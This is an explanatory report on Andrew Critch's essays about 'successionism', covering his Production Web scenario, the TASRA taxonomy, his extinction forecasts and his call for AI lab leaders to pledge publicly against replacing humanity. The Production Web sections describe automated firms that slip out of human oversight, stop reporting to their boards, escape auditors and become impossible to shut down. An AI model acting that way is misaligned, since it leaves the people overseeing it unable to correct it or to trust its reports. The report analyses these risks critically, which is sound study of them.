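# Andrew Critch's calls for AI labs to commit publicly against replacing humanity

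## Critch's work and the idea of machine succession before 2024

Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who also runs a health company. In an October 2024 essay, he gave the name "successionism" to the attitude of people who expect AI to drive humanity extinct within our lifetimes and accept it. He thinks a noticeable share of AI developers hold this attitude, and he has asked the leaders of AI companies to say publicly that they do not. These companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do the full range of human intellectual work. Much of the worry about AGI concerns loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. Critch shares that worry, but for years he has written more about a slower danger that requires no machine rebellion, in which people gradually hand the economy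 over to machines.

Critch finished a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 2013, helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on decision-making, and worked for a time as an algorithmic stock trader. After two years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, he joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2017. He worked there full-time until 2021 and has worked there about one day a week since. The biography on his website lists several side projects. He founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that handles operational work for research groups, and co-founded OpenLetter.net, a small service for hosting public statements. He also designed a system for the Survival and Flourishing Fund that divides philanthropic money based on the assessments of a team of recommenders. His main job is the company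 Encultured AI, which trades as HealthcareAgents. Critch says it collects a patient's medical records in one place, researches a health question and helps the patient prepare for a doctor's appointment.

### Technologists who welcomed a successor

Other people had publicly defended the replacement of humanity well before Critch had a word for it. The best-known episode is a 2015 quarrel between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page, which Musk recounted under oath on 28 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that Page had predicted an AI utopia and called him a "specieist" (usually spelled "speciesist"), someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. In a fuller quotation in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk recalled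 asking what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answering that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived.

This account relies on one man's memory of an argument from eleven years earlier, which he recounted as a plaintiff to explain why OpenAI exists. The gist is easier to believe because the MIT professor Max Tegmark describes Page similarly in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay about industry figures who are untroubled that AI might push humanity aside. According to the essay, Page calls digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution in Tegmark's book and argues that restraining digital minds would be wrong.

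Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training a system through rewards, said in a July 2023 talk that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession." In 2015 he had asked an audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills us all, and then asked whether it was so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. He later told an interviewer that biological extinction was not the point, since understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans."

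Followers of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began in 2022 and wants AI to advance as fast as possible, put it more coldly on their website: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes the line, by way of Business Insider, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Statements from two famous men and a website show that influential people defended the view openly, but not how common it was among people building AI.

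Alexander writes that he at first thought the gap between Page and Musk was unbridgeable, but then found he could imagine futures that would put him on either side. In the first, machines with recognisable hopes, art and politics spread across the galaxy and remember their human forebears fondly. In the second, a machine with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander could accept something close to the first future, provided the machines did not take over by force, but he doubts that developers will build such machines by default.

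### The production web

On 31 March 2021, Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. "Multipolar" means that many firms or states have powerful AI and none dominates. The danger he described does not require anyone to want a successor to humanity. The post centers on a story called the Production Web.

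The scenario begins with competing software companies that sell "management assistants". The software reads a firm's cash flows and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon find that it can also direct their staff. Firms that hold back fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it. The most automated firms negotiate and close deals fastest, and they form a small economy, trading with one another in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing. Eventually they need nothing from any company outside the group. Most of their human workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

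At first people benefit from this, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Courts can do little, since antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare and consumers are happy. Even the firms' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time the answer is clear, people depend on the firms' facilities for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. Production continues to use up things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

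Critch then retells the story with different details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Banks automate themselves, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. In the fastest version, events take a couple of years. His point is that the ending stays the same. He calls a pattern like this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that keeps going whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. In the Production Web, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going.

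On Critch's 2021 reasoning, a pledge from an individual AI company could help but would not be enough. He argues in the same post that aligning or shutting down a particular system or company will not be enough to stop such a process. He does see value in ensuring that every participant strongly prefers not to marginalise or kill off humans, and a lab's public commitment would presumably be a step towards that. But he considers both this and measures to reduce the competitive pressure itself "arguably necessary".

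Commenters on the forum reasonably asked why the owners would end up without air to breathe if each firm's AI did what its owners wanted. An obedient automated chief executive would warn its board and buy oxygen when it ran short. The commenters concluded that the story was about ordinary misalignment, in which machines pursue goals that their owners do not share. In the story, the firms' "true objectives" are opaque parameters left over from early training, which partly supports this reading.

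Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that the boards themselves give some of it up in exchange for speed. In his account, regular check-ins with the board slow a firm down, so each board tells its machine to stop checking in, while wishing that all the other boards would keep theirs checking in. The failure is then in the bargaining between firms. This reply repairs much of the argument, but it adds to the story as posted, and the argument still assumes that no agreement or law arrives in time.

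Two years later Critch put the story into a more academic form with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the same Berkeley center. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell 2023) uses a decision tree to sort the large-scale harms of AI by accountability. The first question is whether any unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, the harm counts as "diffusion of responsibility", and the Production Web is the main illustration. If so, further questions separate creators who expected no major impact, creators who expected a large impact but no substantial risk, creators who foresaw harm and allowed it for profit or influence ("willful indifference"), and criminals and states that meant to do harm.

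The paper gives a tighter causal account than the 2021 post. In its scenario, AI spreads while it is still helping its users. Competition then shifts control from people to machines, because automated firms are quick and prefer to deal with other automated firms. People cannot agree on when to slow down. Once the automated firms form a closed loop of production and consumption, none of them has a commercial reason to protect human well-being.

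TASRA also proposes remedies, which Critch had mostly put off in 2021. He and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they do food and drugs. They suggest that companies could file auditable reports on their use of computing power, and call for at least one institution to monitor whether humanity can still shut down or redirect "the algorithmic economy".

A developer who would be content to see machines take over does not fit neatly into this scheme. The tree classifies cases by whether the creators intend to harm anyone, and a person who regards succession as progress would deny any such intent. The nearest category is willful indifference, but its example is a company that neglects a harmful product because it makes money, which is a different state of mind. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies a related gap in TASRA, which does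 not explicitly consider omnicide, the killing of all humans, even though the Production Web can end that way.

### Spring 2023

While Critch and Russell were preparing that paper, the AI labs came under pressure to say where they stood. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A LessWrong post, *Request to AGI organizations*, asked the labs to share their views on a pause, ideally in statements written or endorsed by their leaders. Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) described pickets outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters and protesters who confronted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with his own warning that AGI could mean "lights out for all of us."

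Critch had signed the pause letter early, but in his post of 24 May, *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023; the "x" stands for "existential"), he called himself on balance a fan of OpenAI. He liked the company's charter and its testimony to Congress, and credited it with doing what it had said it would do. He thought so many critics were joining in attacks on OpenAI because it was more open than other labs, and that this would teach every company to be less forthright.

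Critch was harsher on Microsoft, which he wanted regulators to ban from training large AI models at all. He wrote with regret that safety advocates had been rude for years to Yann LeCun, the AI chief at Meta, and were partly to blame for the poor quality of LeCun's later arguments. He feared that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would get the same treatment. He defended the right to protest but disliked the timing. He most wanted readers of the post to remember his request to be nice to people they disagree with.

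The post is friendly toward AI companies, but its forecasts are grim. Critch expected AGI within ten years and gave humanity about a 20% chance of surviving the next fifty. He put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control system at 15 to 25%. He put the chance of extinction from the interaction of many systems, each "safe" in the sense of obeying its creators and users, at about 50%, citing the Production Web as the reason. In his view, companies could therefore succeed in making obedient AI and humanity could still die out. The October 2024 essay puts roughly the same two risks at 35% and 50%.

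Some readers who replied to *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* thought Critch was too generous to OpenAI. One pointed out that Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had partnered with it. Another tentatively guessed that OpenAI had taken away three to seven years that the world could have used to prepare for AGI.

Another reader pointed out that very few OpenAI employees, and nobody at Anthropic, had signed the pause letter. Critch advised against reading much into this, because statements about AI risk are "notoriously hard to agree on." He expected lab leaders to find a way to express more concern before the end of the year, and invited people to call him wrong if they didn't. The reader expected the same, but had mentioned the letter because it was about slowing down, which neither company had shown much support for.

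The forecast came true almost at once. A second open letter appeared on 30 May, and Meyer (2023) quoted it in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. The letter, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, declares that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Russell and Critch all signed it. Critch may have known it was coming when he made his prediction.

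Signers of that sentence agree that AI carries some risk of extinction and that the world should give high priority to reducing it, but they do not promise to do anything themselves. It doesn't assign the work to anyone, and a company can endorse it without stopping, slowing or ruling out any project. The pause letter, by contrast, had called for a halt that outsiders could verify. A minimal text suits the Center for AI Safety's purpose, which was to make the worst risks easier to talk about and to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously, so that each would know that the others were worried and that the others knew this too.

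It is hard to tell from the statement what its signers want to happen. The word "human" does not appear, although the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war leaves little doubt that they meant human extinction and thought it bad. It is less clear whether they would object to the kind of succession Page and Sutton had in mind. A person who would welcome conscious, curious machine heirs still has good reason to fear Alexander's paperclip machine, and could sign in good faith for that reason alone. The same person might not regard a slow handover to worthy heirs as a "risk". The signers included Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted that people will merge with machines, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who has written against engineering people into something new. The signatures alone do not show whether Altman, Hassabis or Amodei was closer to Kurzweil's view or to McKibben's.

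## The October 2024 essay on successionism

On 12 October 2024 Critch posted *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, an essay written mainly for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. It explains why he was building a healthcare company when he thought AI would probably kill everyone. In the Production Web scenario, competition could drive humanity to extinction whether or not anyone wanted it. The essay adds that some people will see extinction coming and willingly go along with it.

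### An 85% chance of extinction

Critch starts by giving a 20% chance that AGI arrives in 2025 and an 80% chance that it arrives before the end of 2029. He does not expect debate to change his mind, because he sees several separate ways to build AGI and thinks at least one will probably work soon.

He then puts humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. He thinks there is a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems and die out as a result. He places 28 of those 35 percentage points before 2030, meaning that events before then would make extinction unavoidable, with everyone dead before 2040.

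Critch assigns a further 50% probability to what he calls industrial dehumanization, the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. He places 40 percentage points of this between 2030 and 2040. The last humans would then die between 2040 and 2050, from pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three.

The two figures can be added to get 85% only if no outcome counts twice. When a reader asked about this, Critch replied that he counts a death by dehumanization only where no loss of control has already doomed humanity. If a runaway system kills people by taking over their industries, that belongs to the 35%. On his estimates, humanity escapes the early danger in 65 cases out of 100 and then dies out slowly in 50 of those 65. So even if people keep control of the first AGI systems, Critch gives them a 77% chance of extinction.

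In the same reply he quoted his essay as giving 44% for the years 2030 to 2040. The essay now gives 40%, which is 80% of 50%. The 44% would be 80% of 55%, so it may come from an earlier draft or be a slip. Critch also told the reader that he sees an 85% chance of everyone being dead by 2050, but the dated parts of the essay's forecast add up to only 68%. The other 17 percentage points have no dates, and some of those deaths could come after 2050.

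Critch bases his AGI dates on years of research and on private forecasting practice since 2010, but he shows no calculation behind the 35% or the 50%. The only commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay asked Critch for his median dates for superintelligent AI and for his own death, and offered to bet if either was just a few years away.

### People who accept extinction

Critch expects the slow process to end in extinction because he expects a small but increasingly powerful part of humanity to be fine with it. He calls this attitude successionism, "for lack of a better term". A successionist in this sense foresees and accepts human extinction within our lifetimes. Believing that AI will become one or more new species, and even being pleased about it, is not enough. Sutton advises against resisting succession, but he would meet this definition only if he also expected people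 to die out that soon.

Critch lists six attitudes that can lead a person there:

- Egoists and tribalists expect to die someday anyway, and care more about their own goals or their group's than about humanity. Critch compares them to tobacco companies.
- Shortsighted people fix on a near goal and disregard what comes after it, as some oil executives do with global warming.
- Misanthropes think humanity is harmful or evil and may want to punish it, for instance for what it has done to the environment or to other species.
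- "Sacrificial" transhumanists would give up humanity to reach a future of beings who have outgrown it.
- "Sacrificial" romantics find something beautiful in dying, or in everyone dying, for the sake of an artificial loved one.
- "AI parentists" see AI systems as humanity's children, and some of them conclude that our replacement is a normal succession of generations.

He says he has met transhumanists and AI parentists of this sort and believes he has seen cases of the romantic kind. He answers all three mainly by arguing that the sacrifice is unnecessary, because people can develop AI without giving up humanity. He tells misanthropes that extinction is far too great a punishment for anything humans have done.

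The list is broader than the definition. A shortsighted person may never foresee extinction, and an egoist may have no opinion about machine successors. Both could truthfully deny wanting AI to replace humanity and still do everything Critch fears. Only the misanthrope wants people gone for its own sake. One reader welcomed the term and the list but thought the list left out an important group, people who come to believe, for virtuous reasons, that AI systems deserve moral concern. The reader thought these people might be right, but that the current debate on the subject was badly misguided.

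Critch thinks these groups can help one another without agreeing on anything. A developer who resents humanity and one who hopes for digital children can work on the same project without telling anyone what they want it to lead to. This is plausible but hard to check, since the projects would look just like ordinary AI development.

### Obedient machines and the two economies

Much AI safety research aims to make systems do what their developers and users want. Critch welcomes this work, which he thinks reduces the risk of losing control early on, but he objects that an obedient system also obeys successionists. If its owner does not care whether humanity survives, the system can follow instructions perfectly while helping to build an economy that has no place for people.

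He describes that outcome by dividing industry into a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to make and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of those that serve humans and not machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education, entertainment and care for the environment. Succession would happen as the machine economy thrived and the human economy languished.

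Critch classifies industries by whom they serve, regardless of who does the work. One reader missed this at first and worried that industries run by AI would take all the resources, leaving nothing for healthcare even if people still ran it. Another explained that AI might eventually run the hospitals too, but they would still belong to the human economy as long as they treated humans. The first reader accepted the correction, but the worry about resources still seems worth comparing with the Production Web, where machines use up what people need to live.

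The forecast also depends on how soon the machine economy could do without human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could sustain themselves and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. If Lee is right, the owners of the machines will have a selfish reason to keep at least some people alive and well, and Critch's dates for the 2030s look much too early.

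It is harder to explain why a small minority would get its way, since obedient AI would also serve the other 90 or 99% of people, who would presumably tell it to keep them alive. Critch says the process itself makes the willing minority more powerful as it goes on, until they too are dead. He gives little argument for this, but the competition in the Production Web provides a mechanism. People with no objection to a world without humans would have less reason to hold back from automating, so competition would tend to favour them. They would also be the least likely to join an agreement to slow down.

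That repair weakens the theory, because competition strong enough to reward successionists may also be strong enough to drag along people who hate where things are going. This was the point of the 2021 story. Successionism would then make the process faster and harder to stop, but the process might happen without it. The essay does not settle how much of the 50% would remain if every successionist changed their mind.

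### How many developers feel this way

Critch thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and possibly as many as 10%, are okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in the field. Many of them, he writes, "graciously conveyed" that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

These conversations are decent evidence that such people exist and are not very rare. If only one developer in a thousand held the view and Critch had talked to 300 picked at random, the chance that he would have met at least three who held it would be below half a percent.

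But Critch met these people through his work and social circle, so they are not a random sample. Because he is known for writing about human extinction, he will also hear more opinions on it than most people. His estimate could be too high if some of them were only trying out a provocative idea, or too low if others kept quiet because they knew he would disapprove. Critch does not report how many people told him this, what he asked them, or where they worked. A range as wide as 1 to 10% is therefore about as precise an estimate for the whole industry as these conversations allow.

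They also show little about how much power the people he describes have. Ten successionists in junior research jobs matter less than one who runs a lab, and Critch names nobody. He doesn't say whether anyone who told him that humanity should give way was working towards it. Better evidence on developers' views would have to come from surveys and their public statements.

Elsewhere in the essay, Critch uses the same numbers for a different claim. He expects 1 to 10% of all humans, or roughly 80 to 800 million people at today's population, to gradually tolerate the dehumanization of the economy. He can hardly have learned much about this from his talks with AI researchers. People can also tolerate the trend without thinking humanity should be replaced, so the forecast could come true even if very few people ever held the views he heard from his colleagues.

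### Three remedies, and why healthcare

Against the risk of losing control, Critch looks mainly to governments. He wants rules that leave room for many uses of AI but strictly forbid fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of self-improvement by AI. Against successionism he proposes three other things:

1. Social movements that celebrate humanity and help people enjoy being alive.
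2. Laws that require human involvement in industry, for example so that someone is accountable.
3. Businesses that strengthen the human economy.

They do not include pledges by AI companies. Critch concentrates on business, which he thinks effective altruists neglect in favour of policy and technical research. His example is ChatGPT, a product that anyone could use. He says its release did far more to make people take AGI seriously than all the earlier reports and arguments put together. Most people find direct experience more convincing than an argument, and a product that everyone is using creates common knowledge, which helps people coordinate.

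He also expects businesses to support the other two remedies, because a company that makes its money by serving people has a motive to lobby for laws that keep people involved and to sponsor events that make them glad to be human. Critch calls this aim "regulatory capture" by humanity, a term that normally means an industry gaining control over the officials meant to regulate it. He wants humanity to do the same, as a special interest group competing with machines. For that to work, industries that serve people would have to get a good share of the gains from AI over the next five years or so, and countries would have to agree to protect those industries permanently.

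Critch also thinks people could do a huge amount of good with the AI models they already have. The more they achieve that way, he argues, the less tempted they will be to think that only superintelligence can solve their problems, and the weaker the case for taking risks to get it.

Critch prefers healthcare to the other human industries partly because it gives people more years of good health. It's also a demanding place to work out what "aligned" AI should mean, since a medical system has to look after patients while respecting their autonomy and getting their informed consent. Healthcare is fairly safe politically too. If either the United States or China developed much better healthcare, Critch expects that the other would not be too alarmed, whereas a big lead in education or entertainment would raise fears of propaganda. He also hopes that technical ideas about health, such as self-sustenance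 and flexible boundaries, will apply to communities and civilisations as well as to cells and bodies.

Critch also has a company in the field, co-founded with Nick Hay and Jaan Tallinn, which he hopes will move into life extension research between 2027 and 2030. He therefore has a business interest in his proposed remedy for extinction. He is open about this in the essay, which is an account of his own motives, but it is a reason to examine his argument closely. He also gives personal reasons. He thinks he is good at spotting problems more than five years ahead, loss of control gets much more attention than it did when he started, and he would find it worthwhile to help sick people even if humanity did not survive.

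### What readers objected to

The essay drew 40 comments on LessWrong. In the sharpest early one, a reader questioned whether humanity would last long enough to go extinct by the slow route. The reader argued that AI capable of running a whole economy would also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident, even if nobody lost control of it. Critch agreed that extinction within the next decade would most likely come from loss of control, but pointed out that his 50% estimate covers deaths as late as 2050. This clarifies the dates but only partly answers the objection. Critch includes armed conflict among the ways that dehumanization could kill people, but he doesn't explain why society would survive for ten or twenty years once AI made it so easy to kill everyone.

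A month later, he defended the same position in *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), a debate with the host of the podcast Doom Debates about whether extinction would be fast or slow. One LessWrong reader agreed with him, arguing that early AI might be easy to oversee and that frightened people would probably prevent an intelligence explosion. Another replied that the leaders of all the major AI companies were excited about an intelligence explosion and trying to cause one.

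The reader who doubted the slow route also asked how people could sustain regulatory capture without the economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that humans must keep some power over machines, "almost by definition", or die out. He sees healthcare as one place where humans still have that power, because they are the final customers, and he wants them to keep it. He gives humanity about a 15% chance of succeeding.

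This is candid, but it leaves the hard part open, since customers have power only while they have money to spend. Groups that start out with power don't always keep it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI researcher David Duvenaud says that the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings went from absolute power to being figureheads. But English aristocrats and kings mostly lost their power without losing their lives, so the comparison supports Critch's fear of decline better than his forecast of extinction.

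Another reader doubted that a lack of goodwill was the problem. This reader argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, but that they don't agree that it is coming or on which policies would prevent it. AI could help with both by improving how people reason and weigh evidence, and a slow decline would leave years to use it. Critch would have to answer that the willing minority gains power during those years. But the objection is strong, because it implies that successionists are dangerous mainly when others fail to notice what is happening. If it is right, finding out who is willing to see humanity replaced, and making sure everyone else knows, could do more good than another healthcare company.

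Several readers found the plan itself inadequate. One was willing to bet that working through the details would reveal a flaw, and called the balance between human and machine industries "a suspiciously high level of abstraction". Another argued that machines scale so easily that anything specific to humans will soon be tiny by comparison, and that people will last only if those machines share the benefits. A third pointed out that many companies already work in healthcare, education and entertainment, so the area is hardly neglected.

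The bluntest response came from a reader who had not believed the theory of change when the essay appeared and still didn't. The reader thought Critch had conveyed his perspective well but never made the full case, and had probably not persuaded anyone to work on the problem for the right reasons. That seems fair. For the plan to work, healthcare companies would have to grow rich from AI, use their influence to protect people in general and not just their own profits, and win rules that hold in every major economy against competitors who gain by breaking them. Critch gives reasons to hope for the early steps but says very little about the last one, where the competitive pressure he described in 2021 would be strongest.

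## What Critch asks lab leaders to say, and why

In the public commitment, a company or its leader says that it does not want AI to replace humanity and will not work towards that. Neither Critch's essays nor the forum discussions of them quote a post on X in which he asks for this, so the exact wording, the date and who answered remain unconfirmed. His signed posts give reasons to care about what lab leaders say in public, though he offered most of them while arguing about something else.

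### Why a lab's words might matter

Critch (2024) argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, posted on 14 June 2024, that no field of AI research is certain to do good, including technical alignment and safety, so researchers who want to help humanity can't stop worrying about corporate ethics and geopolitics. He wants technical staff to form a "social model", an explicit picture of how other people will apply their ideas. In a later comment, he said that nobody can adequately check whether purely technical research will help or hinder human flourishing without a model of what individuals, businesses and governments will do with it.

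The case for pledges is a short inference from this. Lab leaders have a large say in how their companies use safety research, so what they want for humanity belongs in the social model of anyone thinking of working for them. Making AI more obedient may do harm if the chief executive would welcome machines replacing humanity, and is at least more likely to do good if the idea would appall them.

Critch has been more direct about how published promises can constrain a company. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, he praised OpenAI's charter because employees and outsiders can use it to put "tremendous pressure" on the company over its actions. He couldn't yet tell whether he agreed with OpenAI's approach to superintelligence, but he expected to find out within a year or two because the company was open about its positions. His point about pressure comes close to an argument for public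 commitments, and it holds even if the leaders are insincere, because an employee who objects to a project can quote the charter to a manager who never believed in it.

The argument from common knowledge needs more support. In his 2024 essay, Critch credits products like ChatGPT with creating common knowledge, and rates them well above reports and arguments. By that standard, a signed sentence would do little. But it could show developers who object to human extinction that others in their field do too, which a product can't. Critch learned in private conversations that some developers accept extinction, and what people say in private never becomes common knowledge. Developers who hear such remarks may each assume that the attitude is normal in their field and that they alone dislike it.

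If the heads of all the main labs publicly rejected replacing humanity, each lab would know that the others had too, and none could easily excuse its haste by saying that its rivals don't care whether people survive. The boards in Critch's 2021 story are stuck in a similar way, each wishing that the others would slow down. Knowing what the others want would not end the competition, but it might make an agreement easier to propose.

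Others have made the common-knowledge argument for public statements without referring to Critch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about an October 2025 declaration in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought it important to create common knowledge of the declaration's position, and said people "very clearly do not yet have" that knowledge. He also noted that Nate Soares, another supporter, would have written the declaration differently but backed it to avoid quarrelling over small differences.

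Critch says that successionists of different kinds can "cover for each other." This suggests another use for a public commitment, though he doesn't make the connection himself. If a company hasn't stated a position, an employee who hopes for digital children and one who despises humanity can both pass for ordinary AI enthusiasts. Once the company says it opposes replacing humanity, both are working against its policy, and a colleague who notices has grounds to complain.

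### What a signature would reveal

A commitment could also help outsiders judge which leaders accept humanity's replacement. How much it helps depends on who would sign, as an example shows. The example's numbers are invented for this report, although the starting figure falls within Critch's range of 1 to 10% for AI developers.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 lab leaders, 5% are successionists. Half of the successionists would sign a commitment, and so would 95% of the others. The signers would include 50 successionists and 1,805 others, so a leader who signs has about a 2.7% chance of being a successionist. Of the 145 who refuse, 50 are successionists, or about 34%. Refusing is stronger evidence than signing because successionists refuse at ten times the rate of other leaders.

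The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Successionists who sign | Others who sign | Chance that a signer is a successionist | Chance that a refuser is a successionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 2.7% | 34% |
| 90% | 95% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 4.2% | 6.2% |

In the second row most successionists lie, and in the third many people with nothing to hide decline to sign. Either would make the exercise nearly useless. The third row fits Critch's 2023 advice not to read much into missing signatures on the pause letter, though he suggested thinking better of those who had signed. People could reject that letter for many reasons because it asked for a specific policy. A single sentence against replacing humanity should give honest people fewer reasons to decline, which is the best argument for keeping it short.

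Even in the first row, if ten leaders' attitudes are independent of one another, signatures from all ten would only lower the chance that at least one is a successionist from 40% to 24%. One successionist may be enough to do the damage Critch fears, if that person controls a leading lab.

Of the six attitudes in Critch's essay, the test is also best at detecting those that people hold proudly. Examples are transhumanists who would sacrifice humanity for what comes next and people who regard AI systems as our children. If they were honest, they would refuse to sign, or would sign only after changing the wording. Someone ready to die for an artificial loved one might also refuse. The test works less well on misanthropes who want to punish humanity, because they have a strong reason to lie.

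Lab leaders who are merely selfish or shortsighted would sign, and many would mean it. A selfish person has good reason not to want humanity replaced while they are still alive. AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a similar point in an unrelated exchange, after a critic suggested that Sam Altman could gamble on AI because he was having a bunker built. Barnett replied that Altman would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so it makes no sense to say both that the AI race kills everybody and that he is taking part in it out of selfishness.

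Critch's egoists are people who have accepted that they will die someday anyway, which weakens Barnett's point but doesn't refute it. A bigger problem is that such people need not want extinction or even think about it. In the Production Web story, every board could sign the commitment in good faith and keep automating. The commitment's second half, a promise not to work towards replacement, would prohibit this only if someone had defined what counts as working towards it.

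### Cheap talk and hypocrisy

The obvious objection is that a company can make a public commitment without changing what it does. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a version of this objection from Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, who was not discussing Critch. Bores wrote of "a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. A company could still lobby against audits without breaking a commitment not to replace humanity.

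Readers made a related complaint to Critch in 2023, after he wrote that OpenAI had behaved much as its announcements had led him to expect. One commenter gave the company no credit for releasing its models to the public, because almost any firm with an impressive new product would have done so. The commenter thought OpenAI's charter was a small improvement on what another company would have offered, but objected to the terms of its promise to help a rival that came close to AGI first. The rival had to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and OpenAI could decide which rivals qualified. Mowshowitz, answering Critch in *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence*, agreed that OpenAI's conduct had mostly matched reasonable expectations, except for its deal with Microsoft. That is a large exception, since the deal tied OpenAI to a partner that Critch wanted regulators to shut out of AGI development.

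Anthropic provided a harder test in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critch's 2021 argument gives reason to expect companies to drop any promise that would make them slower than their rivals. A company gives up almost nothing by keeping to a statement that it doesn't want humanity replaced, so it is less likely to retract the statement, but outsiders also learn less from hearing it. Anthropic's commitments were more useful because outsiders could see if the company broke them, and critics have since held the reversal against it.

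Critch's best answer to the charge of empty talk comes from a post about a different complaint: people often accuse labs of hypocrisy for admitting that AI could cause human extinction while continuing to build it. In *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It* (11 September 2024), Critch (2024) replies that some kinds of hypocrisy are good. He calls one of them "reformative hypocrisy", though he thinks it arguably shouldn't be called hypocrisy at all. The hope is presumably that what a lab says will help to reform what it and others do. He thinks attacking labs for this kind of hypocrisy can make humanity less likely to survive, because it punishes them for telling the truth.

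Critch warns that bad hypocrisy can pass for the reformative kind for a long time, so people have to pay enough attention to tell them apart. Extending his argument to a public commitment means welcoming the signature and then watching the company's lobbying, hiring and research plans. This is sensible advice, but it leaves most of the work to the people watching, who can't easily see a company's internal plans.

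*A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* recommends nearly the opposite of what Critch does, though it is not a reply to him. It argues that people who say the industry is endangering everyone's children won't be believed unless they are also willing to call its workers reckless and evil, and to ostracise and punish them. The paper's reason is that parents who see a real threat to their children do not stay polite.

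Stigma would probably get more leaders to sign a commitment against replacement, but it would make the signatures less informative. If refusing could end a career, successionists would sign too. Critch knows that some developers accept human extinction because they felt free to tell him so. Making that view unspeakable might stop people from recruiting for it and make it harder to act on, but it would also hide who holds it. Anyone asking for commitments has to decide whether they mainly want to identify successionists or restrain them.

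The cheap-talk objection also goes too far if it implies that such statements have no effect, because a leader cannot fully control a statement's effects once other people rely on it. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* points out that Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 sentence about extinction voluntarily. The article argues that AI founders kept telling people that AI could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that the public believed it.

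### Successors that some people would accept

Another objection is that a flat promise would rule out futures that thoughtful people find acceptable. Scott Alexander and Barnett both give reasons to think so, though neither was writing about Critch's request. Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* appeared nine months before Critch introduced the word "successionism". In the happier of the two futures it describes, nobody kills humans, but most stay behind on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to human partners. Alexander's condition is that machines must not take over by force. To support it, he imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens may be conscious and more advanced than we are, and they may have hopes of their own, but he thinks even Larry Page would side with the humans. Alexander argues that the rights to life,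 liberty and property come first, and that a species that violates them is not as superior as it believes.

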